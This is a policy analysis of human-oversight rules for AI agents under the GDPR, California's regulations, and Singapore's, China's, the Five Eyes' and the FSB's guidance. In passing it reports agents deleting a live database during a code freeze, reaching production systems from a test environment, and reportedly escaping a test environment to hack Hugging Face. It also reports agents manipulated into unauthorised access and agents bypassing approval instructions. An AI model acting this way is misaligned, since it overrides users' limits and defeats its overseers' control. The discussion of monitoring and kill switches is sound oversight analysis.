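Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. The law makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their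 point of view and contest the decision. An agent that emails rejections to job applicants overnight, with no human involved, falls within Article 22, and the firm would have to show that one of the exceptions applies.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a recruiter who clicks "confirm" 900 times does not take the firm outside the article, because oversight must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a ranking that the recruiter nearly always follows might count too.

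*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what a company must explain about an automated assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. She asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to receive in cases of automated decision-making. Austrian authorities and courts disagreed about how much Dun & Bradstreet had to reveal.

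The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not use either to understand and contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case.

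The firm therefore could not satisfy Ms Novak by sending her the agent's instructions or sixty pages of trace. It still needs the trace to write the explanation, because "actually applied" rules out a plausible account made up afterwards. The Court's suggestion about different data also works well for agents if applied carefully. The firm could add the missing certificate to a copy of her application and run the agent again. If the score varies from run to run, it would need to do this several times, using the same model version and tools as on the night of the decision. A firm that lets its provider update the agent every few weeks may no longer be able to run this test.

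Article 22 of the GDPR appears to be unchanged so far, but it may be amended. In November 2025, as part of the same simplification package, the Commission proposed rewording it to make clearer when companies may take fully automated decisions. The July 2026 regulation amended the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery rules, but not the GDPR. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the consultancy usd, reports that the rest of the package is still in the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

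### California's different approach

California approved the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They apply to technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so human review can take a decision outside their scope. They cover significant decisions, including hiring. A business in scope must notify people before using the technology, give them access to information about how it worked in their case and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The approved regulations give businesses that already use such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply.

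A business stays out of scope if the human reviewer meets all three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse that output together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A recruiter with full authority who looks only at the score would fail the second requirement.

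| Law | What brings the recruitment agent in | Effect of real human review | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Its intended purpose | None on classification; oversight is itself a duty | 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing | Takes the decision out of Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| California's regulations | Replacing or substantially replacing human decisions | Takes the decision out, if it passes the three-part test | 1 January 2027 |

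EU law contains both approaches, and the GDPR is closer to California than to the AI Act. California's test is specific, so an investigator can ask a recruiter about each requirement ("know how to interpret", "review and analyse" and "have the authority"). It also rewards a business for putting a competent person in charge. However, the business initially decides whether it has passed, and if it concludes that it has, these rules do not require it to give the applicant any notice that might lead her to question that conclusion. The AI Act avoids this problem. An employer does not get a more favourable classification by exaggerating its recruiter's role, and it must tell applicants about the system however large that role is.

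### Formal compliance and real control

Laws like these could produce paperwork without giving people control over the agent. The logistics firm can appoint an overseer, train her, keep the logs for six months and install a stop button, and the agent may still make every decision. The recruiter would need sixty hours to read 900 applications properly, at four minutes each. If the firm gives her one hour, she has four seconds for each. She will approve nearly all of the agent's decisions, and if a rejected applicant sues, the firm can point to her approval.

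In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do damage because they lend legitimacy to faulty systems and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. Green wrote about government algorithms that mostly gave advice. Agents make the problem worse because they do more in the time a person needs to check one case.

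Before the postponement, the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, published an article warning that deployers would be tested on whether they could show evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and escalate its problems. This advice is sensible, and inspectors need such evidence, but a firm can produce a great deal of it without anyone having changed an outcome.

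The defence of the AI Act starts from the wording of Article 14, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system and that the measures are "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A recruiter with four seconds per applicant cannot oversee the system effectively, even if she holds a certificate, so an authority could find a breach even though every document was in order. The duty also grows with the agent's autonomy. If the provider lets the agent send rejections as well as suggest them, the old measures may no longer be commensurate, and the provider would then have to add another, such as the overnight queue.

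This is a good answer to the charge that the law itself demands only formalities, but a weaker prediction of what will happen in practice. The Act does not quantify how much oversight a given level of autonomy requires. The European Commission has yet to issue its guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, and the standards that might fill the gap are late. Providers make the first judgement about what oversight is commensurate, and they have an obvious interest in being lenient. Their lawyers will be able to use the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" to argue for less oversight. No authority has yet enforced Article 14, and none can before December 2027.

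If authorities take "effectively" seriously, the consequences for some agents could be severe. Where no person can keep up with an agent, training the overseer better will not make the oversight effective. The provider would have to slow the agent down or limit what it can do, for instance by letting it rank the 900 applicants and draft the emails while a recruiter decides which ones to send. The firm would then have to pay for most of those sixty hours, losing part of the saving it bought the agent for.

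## Government guidance written for agents: Singapore, China and the Five Eyes agencies

The EU's AI Act requires providers to match human oversight to an agent's autonomy and leaves them to work out how. Some governments elsewhere have written guidance specifically for agents that goes further into practical questions, such as which actions a person should approve and what the software should do if nobody responds. Very little of this guidance is binding. Singapore's framework is especially detailed on oversight, while China's measures give more weight to state supervision of sensitive sectors.

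### Singapore's framework

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, announced the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026. It offers guidance to organisations that build or buy agents to deploy, according to her ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. Much of the advice is phrased as "organisations should consider", and the framework sets no penalty for ignoring it.

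The framework covers four areas. The first is assessing and limiting risks before deployment. An organisation considers how much harm an error could do, whether the error could be reversed and how much the agent can decide on its own, and restricts the agent's tools and data based on this. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to someone accountable for it, and users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The other three areas are human accountability, which includes the advice on oversight; technical controls, including testing and monitoring; and responsible use. Responsible use means telling users what the agent can do and whom to contact when it malfunctions, and training those who work with it.

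IMDA describes how one company, Dayos, assessed the risks of an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Based on these scores, the agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though the user confirms the result and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

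This seems a sensible way to ration people's attention, but it relies on the scores being right. The case study treats every action in the lowest tier as reversible. If the agent gives a new password to an impostor, an administrator can reset it again, but the impostor will still know what was in any emails he has read.

### Which actions need approval

The framework advises organisations to define checkpoints where an agent must wait for a person's approval. It lists four kinds of trigger, which fit the earlier cases well:

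| Trigger | Examples from IMDA | An earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in healthcare or law | Rejecting a job applicant |
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data; sending messages; making payments | Deleting Lemkin's live database |
| Atypical | Using a system outside the agent's scope; choosing a delivery route twice the median length | Reaching PocketOS's production database from a test environment |
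| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user chooses | Any change during Lemkin's freeze |

The trigger for irreversible actions, taken literally, covers most of what the refund agent does for a customer, because the agent pays out money and sends emails. Clerks could not keep up with all those approvals, and IMDA does not demand them. It says checkpoints "can include" such actions, and one of its four levels of human involvement requires approval only for payments above a set amount. The shop can use the triggers to identify possible checkpoints, but it still has to choose the $200 threshold itself.

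The trigger for atypical behaviour is harder to build because it depends on detecting that behaviour. Software can easily compare a delivery route with the median, but it can detect that an agent has left its scope only if someone has written that scope down. The framework recommends monitoring from outside the agent. An organisation can set alerts for attempted unauthorised access or repeated failed tool calls, use statistical methods to find unusual behaviour, or have agents monitor other agents.

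When agents act as monitors, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. The latest Singapore Consensus, an international expert report on priorities for AI safety research, raises this concern about using AI to oversee AI (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

User-defined triggers let a cautious customer ask for more approvals than the organisation requires, but they work only if the product has a setting for them. The product Lemkin used had no such setting, so he typed his triggers into the chat.

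### What an approver should see

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, because people find long logs and raw data hard to decipher. Requests should still include useful information, such as the action's risk or a confidence score. For a simple action, such as opening a database, the person can just approve or reject. For a complicated plan, it may be more productive to let the person edit the plan first. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification for approvals as well as refusals. If only refusals needed one, approving would always be less work.

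Short requests can also mislead, as readable explanations of wrong recommendations did in the antidepressant experiment. A request is probably safer if it states the facts of the action without the agent's argument for it. A manager can read "Refund $300, order delivered 45 days ago, limit 30 days" in a few seconds and see grounds to refuse, while "Refund justified under policy, confidence 92%" mostly encourages her to agree. The framework does not explain how to calculate a confidence score, and a score the model makes up for itself may be worse than none.

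Some approvers can't judge an action even when the software describes it clearly. IMDA gives the example of people who use agents for vibe coding and may lack the expertise to review the code. Plain-language descriptions, such as those Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy gives for complex commands, can help them understand what a command will do, but not judge whether the code is sound. Limiting what the agent can access is likely to help these users more than another approval prompt.

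### Unanswered requests and careless approvals

IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default if human supervisors are unreachable, or if the agent attempts something new for which no approval policy exists. If the refund agent tries to pay out $300 at two in the morning, when the manager is asleep, the customer has to wait until morning. The rule about new actions may be the more useful one. If a developer connects another tool and forgets to write a policy for it, the agent can't use the tool until somebody notices, which is much better than the agent using it without a policy until somebody notices.

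Denial isn't always the safe choice, though. If an agent monitoring a company's network asks to disconnect a computer that is leaking customer data, denying the request lets the leak continue. The company would need to authorise a limited emergency action in advance or keep someone on call. The framework doesn't specify how long to wait before treating a supervisor as unreachable, and it leaves the organisation to decide who gets the request next.

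An approver who agrees to everything without reading is harder to detect than one who doesn't answer. In version 1.5, IMDA added two indicators for auditing approvers. A low override rate (how often people reject or modify the agent's actions) may signal rubber-stamping, and a short response time (how long they take to review an action) may signal automation bias or fatigue. Organisations can also look for individuals whose decisions differ sharply from other approvers'.

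Both indicators are easy to collect, because approval software can record the time and outcome of every request. The recruiter who had one hour for 900 applications would stand out. But an experienced reviewer can also be quick, and the framework sets no threshold for either indicator, so an auditor can check whether the firm tracks them but can't use the framework to judge whether the results are acceptable.

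### Safeguards outside the prompt

Version 1.5 also explains more fully why organisations should prefer built-in safeguards to instructions in a prompt. Access controls can block an agent from using a tool or limit it to read-only access. If an agent must follow a fixed procedure, developers can build the sequence into the software. IMDA also notes that prompts tend to differ between users, while an organisation can define a system-level rule once for everyone. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content, which another model may be better at detecting.

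IMDA applies the same preference to approval checkpoints. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask, which is the kind of instruction Lemkin's agent had. The framework also suggests rate limits on tools. These could help with the thousand bad $40 refunds that each pass under a $200 limit, provided the shop limits the day's total as well as the number of payments.

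A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has much stricter safeguards. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and records the attempt. Salaries and bank details stay inside the hardware, so an attacker who tricks the agent can't extract them from it. The director is in command without having to approve each payment. However, a false expense claim below the limit could still get through.

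Built-in limits can also reduce the number of approvals needed. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, let its developers run coding agents in sandboxes, closed environments where an agent can carry out some commands without asking each time. IMDA reports that this was meant to reduce the mental load on approvers. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, similarly sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Before it enables the higher levels, it is adding software that enforces policy while agents run, according to IMDA.

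An organisation can check safeguards like these by trying to get past them. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment and testing whether the agent asks for approval when it should. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, ran a similar test on an agent at the property company City Developments. It used seven accounts with different access rights, asked indirect questions about data outside each account's area, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. An outside auditor could repeat such a test without access to the model's reasoning.

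### X0PA's recruitment agents

X0PA sells recruitment software whose agents do much the same work as the logistics firm's. IMDA presents it as an example of effective human approval in a high-impact field. Recruiters and hiring managers decide at key stages, including shortlisting and final selection. The software shows them matching scores and a rationale for the ranking so they can see the basis for each recommendation. X0PA also warns them in training that its agents may misinterpret unusual career paths, give less confident evaluations of candidates with little data, and miss a candidate's communication style in interviews. Users can override a recommendation, and X0PA can use their feedback to improve the system.

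Both checkpoints are in the right places, since they cover high-stakes decisions under the framework's triggers. How much the first one protects applicants depends on what the recruiter reviews. If 900 people apply and the agent ranks 30 at the top, she may study those 30 carefully before approving the shortlist. By approving it, she also rejects the other 870, perhaps without opening any of their applications. Ms Novak, whose score was low because a register lookup had timed out, would be among them. To find her, the recruiter would also have to sample the bottom of the list, which the case study does not mention.

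The ranking rationale might not reveal the error either. If the model writes the rationale, it could be as unfaithful as a chain of thought, a weakness that IMDA mentions. According to IMDA, Workday, a business software company, uses a recruitment agent that also lists the data it considered and any uncertainties it noted. This list is more useful because a recruiter who read "No response from the accountants' register" would know what to check, as long as the agent recorded it.

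Recruiters' feedback is limited in a similar way because they can only correct the evaluations they look at. If they rarely open low-ranked applications, the system gets little information about the good candidates it missed.

The case study offers little evidence that oversight works. It describes X0PA's arrangements but gives no override rates or response times, the two indicators the framework recommends, so a reader can't tell how often recruiters disagree with the agents.

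### China's implementation opinions

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued implementation opinions on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes them as part of the government's "AI plus" campaign to spread AI through the economy. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions had brought risks such as unauthorised actions and loss of control, and cited a target of more than 70% adoption for agents and similar applications by 2027.

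The Chinese framework's clearest passage on oversight distinguishes decisions reserved for users, decisions that need a user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent may make autonomously, and it calls for clear boundaries between them (full translation in Geopolitechs, *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them. Agents must not exceed what their users have authorised. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) considers these boundaries a key regulatory development.

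Unlike Singapore's triggers, which depend on the action, China's categories depend on who is entitled to decide. China's approach works well for a personal assistant that books train tickets, because it has one obvious user. With the refund agent, the user could be the shop, whose money the agent spends, or the customer typing to it, and they might want opposite decisions. The opinions also don't sort actions into the three categories. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may make payments, delete files or approve loans by itself, which is left to product designers and later rules. Having the final say also doesn't help much once an autonomous agent has sent the money.

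On enforcement, the opinions call for embedded rules, behavioural guardrails and a stronger ability to review, intercept and block what agents do. For important uses, they propose exploring blockchain and related technologies to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable. A blockchain is a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed, so it could stop a company from rewriting its logs after an incident, but it can't show that the company logged everything.

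Much of the document sets out work for regulators and industry, using verbs such as "explore" and "improve". Firmer duties depend on the sector. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide which uses to permit and apply measures such as filing (registering a system with the authorities), testing and product recalls. The document also supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. For office work and entertainment, it relies on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation, including voluntary schemes that rate companies' conduct.

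An office agent may therefore face rules almost as soft as Singapore's, while Geopolitechs expects far stricter filing, testing and auditing for agents in areas such as finance and medical diagnosis. Companies would probably be unwise to treat even the soft rules as optional, because the bodies that wrote them can make them stricter.

TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, gives more practical instructions. In July 2026 its secretariat published a practice guide on deploying and using agents safely. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, PCPD (2026), drew on the guide to write a safety checklist for organisations and individuals. The items include choosing an agent with built-in protections, getting the installation files from official channels and checking that nobody has tampered with them. The commissioner offers the checklist as general reference, not legal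 advice.

### The Five Eyes guidance and the Singapore Consensus

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also issued guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Bengio and colleagues drew on it to compile a list of hazards, along with a TC260 research report, a list of the top ten risks from the security organisation OWASP, and academic papers. The hazards include agents that gain more access than a task requires, actions that nobody records, and harmful actions that nobody can stop.

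The list appears in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, which sets out ten principles for managing such hazards:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

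Several are familiar under other names. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, which would have kept the agent out of PocketOS's production database. Runtime assurance means detecting and containing an agent that drifts outside its authorised behaviour. Interruptibility resembles the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act, but Bengio and colleagues give more specific examples, including kill switches that the agent can't tamper with, at the level of the task, the session and the whole system. The logistics firm could then stop the assessment of one applicant, the whole night's batch, or the agent altogether.

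The principles separate auditability from legibility, which people often combine under "explainability". Auditability means someone can reconstruct what an agent did. The companion report recommends logs that reveal tampering and record tool calls, their parameters and outputs in a structured form. Legibility means people can understand the agent's actions.

An agent can be auditable without being legible, or the reverse. Sixty pages of structured logs may allow an investigator to establish, after a day's work, that the register lookup failed before the agent scored Ms Novak, but a recruiter with four seconds can't do that. If the agent instead writes that Ms Novak "lacks relevant experience", the recruiter understands immediately, but without a log nobody can find out that the sentence is wrong. Singapore's advice on short approval requests mainly improves legibility, while its advice to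 make records of failures impossible to delete improves auditability. An organisation that follows only one of these can reasonably claim to have made its agent more explainable, so there is good reason for a requirement to specify whether it means legibility or auditability.

Developers have to build logging in before an agent runs, because nobody can later recover a tool result that the system didn't record. But they can improve a summary at any time, as long as the underlying record exists.

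Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory and acknowledge that developers and jurisdictions agree less here than in more established areas of AI risk. They treat a principle as a sign of convergence when it appears in several sources, but some of those sources are not fully independent. An official from Singapore's IMDA sat on the steering committee, and the companion report draws on national guidance, including Singapore's framework, so the report's agreement with that framework partly reflects the same people and documents.

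### Where the texts leave the mechanism open

The texts from Singapore and China and the companion report agree on a good deal. All three support limits on what an agent can do, a way to block or stop it, records of its actions and a human role in consequential decisions. They differ more in how much detail they give:

| | Singapore | China | Companion report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary guidance | Policy document, with stricter controls in sensitive sectors | Expert synthesis with no legal force |
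| Human decisions | Four triggers for approval | Three categories of decision; users have the final say | Human oversight as a principle |
| Blocking and stopping | Built-in controls preferred; denial by default | Embedded rules, interception and blocking | Kill switches at three levels |
| Records | Records of failures that nobody can delete | Traceable behaviour in key uses, perhaps with blockchain | Tamper-evident logs of tool calls, parameters and outputs |

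None of these documents prescribes a particular mechanism for enforcing a rule. This is reasonable because a payroll agent and a coding agent need different controls, and a government that required one product or file format in 2026 might regret it a year later. But without a prescribed mechanism, compliance is hard to compare. One company can meet the advice on human approval with a payment tool that won't run until a manager confirms, while another can write "always ask a manager first" in the prompt and claim to have considered the alternatives. Singapore's framework clearly favours the payment tool, but a company that chooses the prompt breaks no rule in it.

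China's requirement that agents stay within their users' authorisation has a further gap, because software can enforce it only if what the user authorised is recorded in a form the software can check. Terminal 3's credential meets this condition by including a maximum transfer, which hardware can compare with each payment. The database could not enforce Lemkin's freeze because it had no way to check it.

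## The Financial Stability Board's guidance for banks

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) drafted advice suggesting that banks treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel controls to them, such as the limits on what each employee may approve. By October it had dropped the idea. Like Singapore's IMDA, the FSB had to decide how people can supervise an agent that they can't watch, but its guidance was for firms whose agents may move customers' money.

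The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies, but its decisions are not binding. It published the consultation version of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June. This version contains 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions, which the FSB calls a "menu" and expects small firms to apply selectively. Comments closed on 22 July, and the final report followed on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the practices are still voluntary in the final report, and human oversight is still the tenth.

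The practices are optional, but *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Skadden, 2026) predicts that they will probably influence supervisors. If they do, a bank that sets no approval limits for its agents may have to explain why to its supervisor.

### Six forms of human oversight

In the draft, the FSB defined meaningful oversight as requiring "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The laws and guidance in earlier sections cover ability and authority more fully than incentive. If a bank rewards volume, as Robodebt's managers did, anyone who stops to question the agent is at a disadvantage. The FSB suggested performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also wanted the people who monitor a system after launch to be different from those who built it.

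The draft lists six common forms of oversight. Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle disputed card payments. The agent reads the customer's complaint, checks the transaction, and either refunds the money or rejects the claim.

| Form | What it involves | The disputes agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person approves every decision | An employee approves each refund and each rejection |
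| AI in the loop | AI helps people monitor, and they respond to its alerts | A second system notices that rejections have doubled since Monday, and an employee investigates |
| Human on the loop | A person intervenes periodically or where necessary | The agent settles routine claims and passes on those where its confidence is low |
| Human in command | A person sets the limits, decides how much autonomy the AI gets and manages its overall impact | The head of disputes allows refunds up to €200 and forbids the agent to block accounts |
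| Kill switch | A person halts or restricts the AI | An employee cuts off the refund tool, and the agent only sorts claims for staff to decide |
| Contestability | An affected person can appeal | A customer whose claim the agent rejected asks for a person to reconsider it |

A bank can combine these forms of oversight, and for an agent it probably should. The FSB's example of a human in the loop is the approval of health insurance claims, where accuracy may matter more than speed. Its example of a human on the loop is a chatbot that alerts staff when software detects frustration in a customer's messages. This trigger has the advantage of not depending on the chatbot to detect its own mistakes, but a customer who calmly accepts a wrong answer won't set it off.

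The kill switch can be a complete shutdown, as with trading algorithms, or a gradual return of work to people. The gradual version suits the disputes agent because customers still need answers when it is off, but it requires the bank to still employ enough people who know how to settle disputes. DIGIT lists the loss of staff skills among the risks in the final report. After a few years of automation, this loss could make people at the bank afraid to use the switch.

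### Why agents got limits and automated monitoring

The FSB intended human-in-command oversight for highly autonomous AI and gave agents as the example. Its reason was mostly scale. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the FSB considered real-time monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as their use grows, and noted that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. As with the shop's refund agent, people can decide in advance what the agent may do, even though they can't review everything it does.

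The FSB accepted that some of the remaining monitoring may have to be continuous or "performed by AI", while institutions and individuals stay accountable. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the international securities regulators' body IOSCO reported in May 2026 that some of its members were experimenting with a similar approach, "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another.

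An AI monitor can read every step, but it may miss the same errors as the agent, especially if both run on the same model. For performance testing, the FSB advised that comparing two systems is most useful when the second takes a different perspective, for instance by using other data or methods. The same should hold for monitors. A simple program that counts rejections per hour might catch a failure that a second language model would wrongly judge acceptable.

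The draft is stricter where an agent handles money. The FSB suggested human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, records of every transaction, and restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the payment. A bank that did all this would have people back in the loop for its riskiest actions. The FSB also recommended monitoring which tools and data an agent uses. If the disputes agent starts opening the records of customers who haven't complained, the bank should find out why, even if the agent's decisions look fine.

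The FSB was less convincing on what to do when nobody can explain a system's output. It suggested compensating controls, including more human oversight, such as closer scrutiny of outputs. But an employee who can't find out why the agent rejected a claim has little to scrutinise. Tighter limits on use, which the FSB also suggested, don't depend on understanding the agent. The soundest option is the FSB's last resort of choosing a more explainable system, or no AI at all, even if the alternative performs worse.

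### What respondents argued

The responses the FSB (2026) published came from bankers' associations in several countries, insurers' groups, small technology vendors and at least one private individual. Industry's main worry was that the FSB's menu of practices would become rules. The Global Financial Markets Association, GFMA (2026), asked the FSB to keep the text principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral, and argued that neither the practices nor the case studies should become prescriptive requirements. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI can create risks.

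There is a good case for not setting uniform requirements. A €200 limit might be sensible for card disputes but far too low for corporate lending, and the controls a global bank needs would overwhelm a small lender with paperwork. Any figure the FSB chose would also become outdated. The drawback, as with Singapore's framework, is that outsiders can't easily compare how well firms comply.

Some respondents wanted more detail. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind the AIUC-1 certification standard, proposed measuring how long a bank takes to detect, contain and reverse an agent's erroneous actions. It also asked for a common way to classify incidents so that banks could learn from each other's failures. These measures seem more useful than a count of approvals. They would leave each bank free to choose its own controls, which ought to address part of GFMA's objection.

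The draft's practice on human oversight does little for a customer whose money an agent has sent to the wrong account, although reversal matters most to her. The practice includes contestability, and its example is a customer who appeals against a refused loan. A bank can reverse that refusal by granting the loan. A customer whose payment was misdirected could win her appeal and still be without the money if the recipient has spent it. The practice mentions redress but does not specify who bears the loss or how quickly the bank must reimburse her.

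### What the final report changed

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final report. A Reuters article in The Express Tribune attributes this to the feedback, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls involved. It also mentions policymakers' concern about recent incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. DIGIT reports that a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

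The final text calls for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based approval triggers. The draft already recommended approval checkpoints for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope, so this looks like firmer wording of existing advice. It is still an improvement, because auditors can test triggers that a bank has to state clearly. For the disputes agent, a trigger could be a refund above €200 or a request to send the money to an account other than the one that paid. Banks choose their own triggers and could reasonably start with Singapore's four categories.

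The FSB's more interesting change was to remove the term "synthetic employees". It now asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. For example, an agent told to reduce a backlog of disputes might meet this goal by rejecting every claim with a missing document. An employee would know not to do this without having to be told.

The analogy between AI agents and employees was partly useful. Banks give employees their own logins, restrict their access and stop one person from both requesting and approving a payment, and these controls work for AI agents too. But a bank can apply them without calling the agent an employee. Personnel controls also rely on people who understand unwritten rules and can lose their jobs. A manager who thought of an agent as an employee might trust it with a vague instruction because it had performed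 well for six months.

The FSB's reason for dropping the phrase also applies to human-in-command oversight. If agents interpret goals in unexpected ways, a person who governs an agent by setting its goals has less control than she thinks. A cap built into the refund tool works however the agent interprets its goals.

### When limits set in advance count as oversight

A person who sets a cap in January and never looks at the agent again has arguably configured it without overseeing it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that some oversight has to happen before the agent acts, because intervening in single actions defeats the purpose of using an agent, and reviewing overall patterns comes too late for harms that only become visible afterwards. The paper presents this early oversight as a complement to intervention, which the person still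 needs for the cases she has marked in advance.

Their example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It declines meetings on her behalf, each time for a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She considers mentoring a central part of her job and would reject this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

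To prevent this, the head of disputes has to write down what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda for the bank's disputes agent, with four kinds of content. She would state the agent's purposes in order of priority, such as correct decisions before fast ones. She would set limits on its actions and data, such as the €200 cap. She would list what the agent should consider when no rule settles a case, for example that someone who has just lost money to a fraudster may struggle to produce tidy paperwork. And she would define when the agent must hand over to a person, including when there are signs of drift across many cases.

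The human-in-command model mostly covers the boundaries. The considerations are harder, because employees learn them through training and conversation and rarely see them written down. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask an employee whether she understands why something matters and correct a misunderstanding. Having the same conversation with an agent may not change how it acts.

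The overseer doesn't have to foresee every case, which Baum and colleagues consider impossible because a reason that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another. They ask her to write an agenda, inspect what the agent does when it runs, correct whatever the agenda missed, and repeat the process. Oversight therefore includes inspection. It also includes a mechanism that makes the agent follow the agenda, which they write is only "articulated intent" without one.

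By their criterion, the agent follows the agenda if changing the agenda would change its behaviour. A bank could test this by rerunning 200 old claims several times with and without the sentence about paperwork and comparing the decisions. If the rejection rate for fraud victims stays the same, the sentence probably has no effect.

Baum and colleagues also hold the person who sets the agenda answerable for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This would stop a bank from blaming the software. It may be harsh on a careful manager who had two days to write the agenda and no say in the choice of agent.

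### Where advance limits break down

Baum and colleagues locate failures in specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The head of disputes may leave something important out of the agenda, a developer may implement it wrongly, the agent may not follow it, or nobody may notice the result. They also consider the objection that the arrangement could create an illusion of control. This is a serious risk in a bank, where a signed twenty-page agenda would impress auditors even if it gave managers little real control. Their paper is a philosophical argument built on an invented example, so it can't show how well real managers would do the job.

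The problem of scale recurs with inspection. If the agent treats customers who complain by post unfairly, and they make up 1% of claims, a random sample of 100 claims has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including none of theirs. Even if the sample includes one, its rejection may look reasonable, like each of the declined meetings. Comparing rejection rates for post and email would expose the problem quickly, but someone has to think of doing it. Customers' appeals help because the people the agent has wronged know things that the bank doesn't, but some of them will have gone months without their money by the time appeals reveal the problem.

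The account also works best when one person holds the role, as the research-group leader does. In its response to the FSB, the vendor Certavixx Technologies warned that banks divide responsibility for an agent among teams for model risk, cyber security, data, conduct and suppliers, and that no team is accountable for the authority the bank has delegated to the system as a whole. Certavixx sells to this market, but its description is plausible. At such a bank, the security team might set the agent's permissions and the conduct team its fairness rules, and nobody would be in a position to notice if the two conflicted.

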